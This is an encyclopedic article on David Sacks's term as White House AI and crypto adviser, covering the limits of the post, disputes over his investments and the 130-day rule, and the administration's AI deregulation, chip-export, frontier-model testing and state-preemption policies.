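# David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar

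## What the post was, what powers it had and how it ended

The Special Advisor for AI and Crypto is a White House post that Donald Trump created for his second term. Its holder advises him on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. David Sacks, a technology investor, held the post from 20 January 2025 to 26 March 2026. Trump and the press called him the "AI and crypto czar".

Sacks, who was born in South Africa, became known as chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal in its early days, alongside Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. He then founded Yammer, an office messaging company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He also co-hosts All-In, a popular podcast on technology and politics. In June 2024 he co-hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home with tickets at $300,000 each, according to Bloomberg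 Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024). The event raised $12 million, according to SFist (2025).

Trump announced the appointment on 5 December 2024, six weeks before he took office. According to the *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump Announcing the Appointment* (2024), Sacks would guide policy on AI and crypto, make the United States "the clear global leader" in both, "safeguard Free Speech online", and work on a legal framework for the crypto industry. He would also lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts. The PCAST role drew little notice at the time, but Sacks moved to it in 2026.

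### What a czar can do

"Czar" is Washington slang for an official whom the president picks to coordinate one subject across the government. The word misleadingly suggests command. Five days after Sacks's appointment was announced, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar Faces 'Tough Job' to Promote Industries* (2024) reported that, as a White House adviser, he "has no legal authority". A Senate-confirmed officer, such as a cabinet secretary, holds an office created by Congress and uses the powers Congress gave it. The head of a regulatory agency can issue rules, bring cases and spend the agency's budget. Sacks could do none of this. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the president's science adviser. Congress created that office in 1976, and its director needs the Senate's consent.

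Sacks had a role under executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to federal agencies. An order binds the officials who receive it, as long as existing law allows them to carry it out. A president cannot use one to make or repeal a statute, or to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The next president can cancel it with a signature, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's order on AI. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump could tell the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, but he could not overturn them himself.

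Two executive orders gave the Special Advisor roles that other officials could not easily ignore. The January 2025 order made him one of three officials responsible for drafting the AI Action Plan, and the December 2025 order gave him a part in the campaign against state AI laws. Sacks could not sign regulations, but the officials who could had to consult him or attend meetings he chaired. The rest of his power came from speaking directly to Trump, which gave agency heads who heard from Sacks reason to think the president agreed with him.

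The arrangement produced its fastest results in crypto. On 23 January 2025 Trump signed an order creating the President's Working Group on Digital Asset Markets, whose members included the Treasury secretary and the heads of the main financial regulators. WilmerHale's *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Strengthen American Leadership* records that Trump made the Special Advisor its chair. The same order banned work on a central bank digital currency, a digital dollar that the Federal Reserve would issue. In March a second order set up a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve from coins the government already held through forfeiture. The working group reported in July, and the White House (2025) presented its recommendations as a roadmap for regulators and Congress, centered on new rules for digital asset markets. That month Congress also passed the GENIUS Act, a law on payment stablecoins, which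 are tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* credits Sacks with a key role in this agenda. His "personal favorite" among the changes was the defunding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which he regarded as the most aggressive enforcer against the industry. Because the stablecoin rules are set by statute, they will outlast the administration unless Congress repeals them. The bitcoin reserve has only an executive order behind it, and in January 2026 the White House official in charge of it was still citing legal obstacles to setting it up.

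### 130 days

Sacks did the job part-time and without pay, as a special government employee. The U.S. Code's *§ 202. Definitions* defines such an employee as someone who performs temporary duties for no more than 130 days in any 365 consecutive days. Spread evenly, that is about two and a half days a week.

The part-time arrangement was deliberate. Before the inauguration, Sacks said on All-In that a "key man" clause in Craft's legal documents would probably rule out a full-time post. (Such clauses typically let a fund's investors halt new investments if a named partner stops giving the fund his time.) In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's ranking Democrat, cited press reports that Trump's team had designed a bigger role for Sacks and then scaled it back because he would not leave Craft. She also quoted him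 as saying he would spend half his time in Washington "guiding policy" and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge". The same press reports said Sacks also wanted to avoid Senate confirmation, which is doubtful because White House advisers do not normally need it, whether or not they work full-time. Full-time status would, however, have subjected him to stricter ethics rules.

His tenure lasted about 430 calendar days, so an even half-time pace would have meant roughly 153 days of work. Read literally, the statute permits this, because the 365-day window rolls forward and days from early 2025 drop out of it in early 2026. But the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflict-of-interest rules in the executive branch, points to a Justice Department opinion that service for part of a day counts as a full day. An adviser who worked mornings for the White House and afternoons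 for his firm, five days a week, would therefore reach the limit in about six months.

On 17 September 2025, Warren, four other senators and three House members wrote to Sacks to ask whether he had already passed the 130-day limit (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on 29 May 2025 if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. They were writing on the 167th business day. Craft had told a reporter that Sacks was splitting his weeks between the two coasts to stay under the limit, and the White House had said that it counted only days on which he worked as czar. The lawmakers complained that no exact total was public, and noted that a White House colleague had reportedly said Sacks had "no intention of leaving".

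They asked for his personnel form, a list of every day he had worked, and the name of whoever kept the count. They also asked how many days he had spent in Washington, whether he had taken meetings or answered email on White House business from California, and whether he had done official work in Washington away from the White House grounds. These details matter because, under the part-day rule, the White House could have missed many workdays if it counted only his days in Washington.

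The count mattered because a special government employee, unlike a regular federal employee, may take private pay for government work, and Sacks was still a general partner at Craft. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury of New Mexico had also introduced a bill to tighten the rules for such employees. The bill would have made his financial disclosure public and required the ethics office to agree before the White House waived any conflict of interest, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025).

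### The investments

Worries about conflicts of interest began within days of the announcement, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) is an early example. The main law, the U.S. Code's *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), is a criminal statute that expressly covers special government employees. The Office of Government Ethics explains in *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) that an official must stay out of any "particular matter" that would have a direct and predictable effect on his own finances, unless he first obtains a waiver or a regulation exempts him.

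Sacks sold some assets and obtained waivers for others. Weiss (2025) reported from an ethics memo that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings by March 2025, at least $85 million of it his own. Before he took the job, they had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and Sacks had held shares in the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. In June the White House posted a further memo on AI, which according to Axios (2025) showed that he was divesting from developers of large AI models and from big cloud companies, including Musk's xAI and Meta.

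The crypto waiver dates from 5 March 2025. According to The Lever, the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". In ethics law that phrase means rules and policies that affect a whole industry, rather than a contract or lawsuit involving one company. Under this wording, Sacks could help shape a stablecoin bill that would raise the value of his holdings, but the waiver would not have covered matters such as an enforcement case against a single exchange in which he had a stake.

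According to Warren, the White House reasoned that Sacks's remaining crypto interests were a small part of his wealth. Through Craft he still held stakes in private digital asset companies that he could not readily sell, worth less than 3.8% of his investment assets. The White House accepted that he could affect their value, but judged them "not so substantial" as to compromise his service. That share could still be a large sum. Press estimates put his fortune at about $2 billion, and if his investment assets were anywhere near that, 3.8% would be about $76 million. Warren could not check the amount because Sacks's disclosure form was confidential. One of Craft's crypto holdings was the platform BitGo, which the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* lists as "exited in 2026", so the firm held it throughout his first year in the post.

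The AI holdings drew more attention. On 30 November 2025 the *New York Times* published an investigation by five reporters, which concluded that Sacks had positioned himself to benefit personally from his government role. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* gives the paper's figures. He and Craft kept 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Another figure, 438, covers companies that the disclosures class as software or hardware makers but that market themselves as AI businesses. Gizmodo presents the 438 as additional to the 449, but the two groups must overlap because their sum exceeds 708. An NPR report carried by The Public's Radio also counted more than 400 AI-linked holdings in public documents. Nusca (2025), in *It's good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar*, noted that the Times also reported that All-In had co-hosted an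 AI summit at which Trump was the headline speaker.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked the rigorous analysis a waiver needs. She compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance" because, she said, the White House was telling Sacks that it would not prosecute him for acts that would ordinarily break the conflict-of-interest law.

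Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. On All-In he said that he had given up positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars "at a substantial cost to my net worth", and that the Office of Government Ethics had concluded that he had no conflicts. He hired a defamation law firm to write to the Times, which stood by its reporting. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Musk defended him. In *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, Shontell (2025) made the most considered case for him. She granted that Sacks and his friends would "naturally benefit" from good AI policy, but thought this a minor drawback if it meant having someone involved who understood the technology. Sacks told her that Washington had too many "Think Tank intellectuals" with no feel for how the industry works or how much damage their ideas could do.

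Sacks's claim that the job cost him money is plausible, because shares in the leading AI companies have risen a great deal since he sold. But that loss doesn't show how much he stood to gain from the assets he kept. He also claims more support from the ethics office than the crypto waiver shows. In the waiver, as Warren quoted it, the White House said only that it had consulted the office and that the decision was its own. The waiver also suggests that he had a conflict of interest, since there would otherwise have been little reason to issue it.

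The critics' evidence is also incomplete. The Times counted Sacks's stakes but not their dollar value, and many may be tiny. Gizmodo singled out the paper's example of Anduril, a defense company in Craft's portfolio. Anduril won a $159 million Pentagon contract in September 2025, two months after the AI Action Plan urged closer ties between the military and American AI companies. An Anduril spokesperson told the Times that its talks with the Army had begun before the plan came out. The example shows that Sacks had an interest in the policy, but not that he did Anduril a favor.

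### Departure and succession

Sacks gave the 130-day limit as his reason for leaving. "I had 130 days. We've now used up that time," he told Bloomberg Television on 26 March 2026, as quoted in PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*. The day before, the White House had named 13 members to PCAST, with Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairs. Sacks presented the move as widening his remit because he could now make recommendations on technologies besides AI, though the council's role is only advisory.

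The first reports conflicted. Fox Business quoted a senior adviser to the president who said that Sacks would keep his czar duties alongside the new role: "David will always be his crypto and AI czar". The quote reads more like praise than a statement about his duties, and Sacks's account a day later contradicts it. Later coverage treats March as the end of his tenure. Trump had established the council in January 2025 and filled its seats in March, though Fox Business reported that it was created that week.

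Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had been the White House's senior policy adviser on AI since the start of the term. Curi (2026) wrote in *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble* that Krishnan "carried the torch" for Sacks after March, until he left at the end of June. Curi also reported that Sacks kept talking to Trump and arguing for light regulation, which suggests that his access had never depended much on the title.

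On 19 September 2026 Trump announced that he would form an "AI Force", modeled on the Space Force from his first term, and invited "High I.Q." candidates to apply to be AI czar. The announcement surprised his advisers. People close to Sacks told Curi that he probably would not return. She expected investment conflicts to push Trump toward people already in the government, since anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI might have to sell shares just before their companies went public. The people she named to watch included Krishnan, Sacks's podcast co-host Chamath Palihapitiya, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

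On 4 October Trump chose an insider who was not on the list, naming Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he now called the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes the force's job as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. The job as described does not include crypto, which was part of Sacks's title.

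Clayton's position is stronger than Sacks's in most respects. The Senate confirmed him to an office that Congress created, so he has no 130-day limit. He also has the staff of the intelligence director's office, while Sacks had no agency behind him. The other members of Clayton's task force also run government offices. They include Michael, Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This is a more formal arrangement than Sacks had, since his influence came mainly through his own conversations with the president. But Clayton also has the full-time job of overseeing the country's intelligence agencies, which may leave him less time for AI than the two and a half days a week Sacks had. His new title also gives him no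 more legal authority over AI companies than Sacks had. He can ask Ferguson to look into a company, but only the Federal Trade Commission can bring the case.

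## What deregulation meant in federal AI policy

In Trump's AI policy, deregulation meant removing obligations from AI developers and refusing to require government approval before they release a model. It did not mean a smaller role for the government, as the administration also used federal land, permits and loans to get data centers built, put conditions on the AI that agencies buy, and offered public financing for exports of American AI.

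### Removing Biden's rules

There were few federal AI rules to remove. Joe Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required developers of certain very powerful models to give the government information about them, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers did not have to wait for permission. The order also put duties on the owners of large computing clusters and on cloud companies with foreign customers. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some control over industry, and the duties probably did not reach most AI systems, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

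According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office. Critics of the order had expected it to lead to the approval regime he refused. The White House later wrote in the AI Action Plan that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

Three days later, in January 2025, Trump signed the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It committed the government to "global AI dominance" and gave the national security adviser, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and Michael Kratsios 180 days to write an action plan. The three also had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the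 law allowed.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan's three "pillars" contain more than 90 federal actions, as Hujber noted for the innovation policy group SSTI. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is more varied than the administration's speeches about red tape suggest.

The first pillar, on innovation, contains most of the deregulation. Kratsios's office would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and the budget office would work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The pillar also includes a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations, to ensure that none rested on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Another clause, on withholding money from states with burdensome AI laws, belongs to the later fight over preemption. The rest of the pillar includes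 support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as well as worker retraining and wider use of AI in government.

The second pillar, on construction, covers faster permits for data centers, more electricity from geothermal, nuclear and other sources that can run on demand, and chip factories in the United States. The third, on foreign policy, pairs the export of American AI to allies with tighter controls on what adversaries can buy.

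The plan also covers safety in several places, though it rarely uses the word. The White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and proposed a research program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and resistance to attack. It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. According to Just Security, some AI safety advocates gave many of the recommendations qualified support.

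The strictest proposal, on biosecurity, would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The White House wanted this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The administration was therefore willing to impose a safety requirement when the danger seemed concrete enough, but it placed that requirement on laboratories and asked AI developers only to cooperate.

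The plan is a list of recommendations and does not by itself legally bind anyone, including developers. Each recommendation needed an agency to act under its existing powers or Congress to provide money.

Sacks was jointly responsible for the AI Action Plan and promoted it, but it is hard to tell which recommendations came from him. He signed the introduction with Kratsios and Marco Rubio, who was acting national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, an adviser in Kratsios's office, as the primary staff drafter. In the release announcing the plan, the White House (2025) quoted Sacks on the need to "center American workers and avoid Orwellian uses of AI", and his podcast co-hosted the launch.

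### The three orders signed with the plan

Trump signed three executive orders at the launch, and these did bind federal agencies. All three gave a role to Kratsios's office but didn't mention the Special Advisor, so Sacks had no formal part in carrying them out.

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a White House order, covers data center projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or meet other tests, such as $500 million in committed investment. It required the Commerce Department to start a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. It also opened federal land, including sites on military bases, and shortened environmental reviews. The federal aid can be entirely exempt from environmental review if it covers less than half of a project's cost, because agencies then presume that they lack substantial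 control over the project.

The White House's export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), created a program for groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The Commerce Department selects packages to receive priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. Companies must still obey export controls. Both orders are industrial policy because the government chooses projects and helps pay for them.

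The third order is the best test of whether the policy was consistently deregulatory. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) allows agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty, and it must be ideologically neutral. The order's leading example of a "dogma" to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion. New contracts must include these terms. If a vendor breaks them and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

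The administration can reasonably argue that any customer can set terms for what it buys, and that a company that dislikes the terms can keep selling to everyone else. Trump wrote in the order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. The order also lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing, for example, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), and it allows exceptions for national security systems.

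But developers usually adapt one underlying model for many customers, so a condition on federal sales can also affect what the public gets. The order requires officials to judge whether a model's answers are truthful and neutral, after the president has named one set of ideas as a distortion. It's hard to call this deregulation, since a government that objected only to interference with AI developers would have had no reason to write the order. The order is much narrower than a rule for the whole market, but it created a new federal standard for the content of AI systems while the administration was removing others.

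### Chip exports

Sacks argued that the United States would win the AI race if most of the world built on American chips and models. A country that buys its data centers from American companies tends to keep using their software, and its developers learn American tools. If the US government blocks sales, he said, customers will turn to Huawei, the Chinese chip and telecoms company, which will use the revenue to catch up. On this view, export controls on friendly countries help China set the standard.

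The first target was Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that the rule would have required licenses worldwide for certain advanced chips and imposed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Close allies would have had largely free access, while most other countries would have faced limits. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the insult to dozens of countries placed in a "second tier". The bureau promised a replacement without giving a date, and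 on the same day warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips.

Sacks accompanied Trump to the Gulf that week. Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, Humain, announced a large purchase of Nvidia chips, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to host an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. In November the Commerce Department authorized chip exports to Humain and the Emirati company G42, allowing each up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips.

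Critics of the deals feared that chips would be smuggled to China, or that Chinese companies would rent computing power in Gulf data centers. G42 had earlier done business with Huawei. Sacks replied that the fear of smuggling was exaggerated because the chips sit in server racks weighing about two tons, which an inspector can visit and count. Such counts could reasonably address large-scale smuggling, but they would not show who is using the chips remotely.

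Sales to China itself were more contentious. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall within earlier export limits. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a license to sell it to China, which in effect stopped sales there. The administration reversed itself in July, and Sacks defended the change by arguing that Huawei should not have the whole Chinese market to itself. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the U.S. government taking 25% of the proceeds.

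The national-security objection is that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. Huawei cannot make enough good chips to meet their demand, so American chips would add to China's total supply, not merely displace Huawei's. The White House's Action Plan also supports this side of the argument. It described denying adversaries advanced computing as a matter of national security and proposed location checks on chips to keep them out of "countries of concern".

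Sacks's argument is much stronger for the Gulf than for China. Gulf buyers can choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and a sale may well determine which they depend on. China's government wants its own chip industry regardless of what the United States sells. Sacks came close to conceding this a few days after the H200 decision, when he said China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

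### Mythos and the order that Trump did not sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software at an unprecedented pace. The company withheld it from the public but gave a group of companies access through Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their defenses (CNN, 2026). The administration had tested models only with their developers' agreement and had rejected any requirement for approval before release. It now had to consider a model that could help attackers break into banks, hospitals and its own networks.

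Its first response was more voluntary testing. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website, according to CNN.

The White House meanwhile drafted an executive order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that most of it dealt with the government's own cyber defenses. The disputed part was a voluntary process in which a developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government and selected partners early access, for up to 90 days before release, so they could find and patch vulnerabilities. The National Security Agency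 (NSA) would run the classified tests that set the threshold. The drafters added a sentence saying that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, with the heads of AI companies attending. About three hours before the ceremony, with some of them already flying to Washington, the White House called it off. Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Sacks had given up the czar's post almost two months earlier. Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

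Sacks reportedly objected that voluntary review could become licensing in practice. A company that skipped the process might look reckless, customers and officials might come to expect a government assessment, and a later president could make the process compulsory. Developers would then need government clearance for their models, much as drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Sacks also reportedly warned that reviews would slow American companies and let China take the lead.

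It is uncertain how much his call mattered. One official told reporters that Sacks had "derailed" the order by phoning without his colleagues' knowledge. An Axios source agreed that Sacks "hated it" but said the order was derailed mainly because Trump himself disliked regulation, and dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Both sources were anonymous and may have held grudges. Some of Trump's allies supported review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had asked for mandatory testing.

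Frazier and Rozenshtein argued for the order. They accepted that 90 days is a long time in a fast-moving industry, that CAISI might lack the staff to review every model, and that officials who help choose early users can favor some companies over others. They also accepted that a voluntary program can become the template for a compulsory one. But they thought the order was worth these drawbacks, because without an agreed process the government would still seek access to models, privately and on terms that changed from case to case. Ball, who had by then left the White House, called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein also expected that if a serious AI-enabled attack came first, a panicked response would restrict companies far more than the draft would.

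### The June order and the export ban

Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after postponing it. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) described the text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published in May. The main change cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Industry representatives had complained that the longer window would delay products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, so the cut was not necessarily Sacks's doing. A LessWrong commentary, *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, welcomed the cut, arguing that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle, but predicted that the leading labs would have no real choice about taking part.

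Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days end with the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public may have to wait longer. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, based only on their cyber capabilities. An expert at IAPS, a think tank, pointed out that future models may be dangerous in other areas too. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House contrasted this partnership with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". OpenAI said that week that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

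The order's bar on licensing means only that the section on frontier models cannot serve as authority for a mandatory permit. Another clause preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the model's public version. Anthropic would need a license to export the models or even to transfer them within the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company called the order a misunderstanding but cut off every customer to comply. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier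 AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Access returned after the department relaxed the controls on 30 June, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

OpenAI changed its plans in the meantime, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process was by then voluntary in name only, because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. The center, a liberal think tank and frequent critic of Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) also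 described the controls as the licensing regime that the June order had disclaimed.

These events partly support Sacks's warning, since developers were soon waiting for the government to agree to their model releases. But the government compelled them under export-control law, which the Commerce Department could have used even if Trump had never signed the June order. The episode fits Frazier and Rozenshtein's prediction at least as well, because the voluntary framework did not yet exist when the department acted against Anthropic, and officials improvised.

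### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework in early August, and White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. According to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the administration decided not to publish the framework, so that only the participating companies would know the details.

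Most of what is known about the framework comes from leaks. In another Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, companies must limit employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the government take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

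The framework leaves out open models. This follows from the Action Plan's support for them, and it spares small developers a process built for large companies. But the gap is odd in a policy about hacking, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reports that the framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release. A breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had drawn attention to this omission.

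Secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that were shown the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Axios reported that even the companies that saw the text were working partly from memory. By 13 October the White House had still not released it, and the unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) included which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

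## The attempt to override state AI laws

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written their own. From 2025, the Trump administration tried to stop many of these laws, and Sacks was its most visible advocate for doing so.

### How Washington can displace a state law

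An act of Congress is the surest way to override state AI laws. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, or set a standard that a company cannot meet while also obeying state law. A federal agency can do the same by regulation, but only if Congress gave it power over the subject.

A court can also strike down a state law on constitutional grounds, for example because it unduly burdens interstate commerce or violates free speech or equal protection rights. This isn't strictly preemption, because no federal statute or rule displaces the state law.

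Conditions on federal grants can pressure a state to drop a law, but the state can keep the law by giving up the grant. An agency can add such conditions only as far as Congress allows, and courts expect them to relate to the purpose of the grant.

An executive order can only direct federal officials to pursue these methods, as National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework* (2025) pointed out five days after Trump signed the December 2025 order. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

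### From the moratorium to the executive order

House Republicans first tried legislation, adding a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions to Trump's budget bill in May 2025. The bill included no federal rules to replace those laws. Sacks publicly supported the ban. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas recast it as a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop it. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years collapsed within days, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* attributes the defeat to objections about child safety and states' rights from both parties and from Republican governors.

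Three weeks later, the White House again proposed using federal money to discourage state AI rules. The AI Action Plan, which Sacks was jointly responsible for writing, recommended withholding AI-related federal funds from states with burdensome rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" laws. The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the agency's work. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the commission could step in if a state law was prohibiting "modern infrastructure", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*. The FCC opened an inquiry in September.

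In November, House leaders looked for a way to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. Trump called for a single federal standard, and Sacks lobbied for the measure. Opponents in both parties kept it out of the bill. The AI provisions that passed concern how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

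Trump then turned to an executive order. Days before Trump signed it, Sacks argued on X that preemption was a question of jurisdiction and not an amnesty for AI companies. He tried to answer concerns about child safety, local communities, creators and censorship. At the Oval Office signing on 11 December, he said the administration would oppose only the most onerous state laws.

### What the order required

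In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and gave the Special Advisor a role in nearly every section.

| Section | Task | Deadline | Special Advisor's duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The attorney general creates a task force solely to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Advise "from time to time" on which laws warrant a challenge |
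| 4 | The commerce secretary publishes a list of onerous state laws and of laws to refer to the task force | 11 March 2026 | Advise on the evaluation |
| 5(a) | The Commerce Department makes states with listed laws ineligible for certain broadband funds, as far as federal law allows | 11 March 2026 | None |
| 5(b) | Agencies assess whether they can put similar conditions on other discretionary grants | None | Advise the agencies |
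| 6 | The FCC chairman starts a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list appears | Advise the chairman |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman issues a statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | Advise the chairman |
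| 8 | The White House recommends legislation that preempts conflicting state laws | None | Write it jointly with Michael Kratsios |

Sacks was therefore directly responsible only for the legislative recommendation. His advisory role with the two commissions was still unusual, because Congress designed both to work with some independence from the White House.

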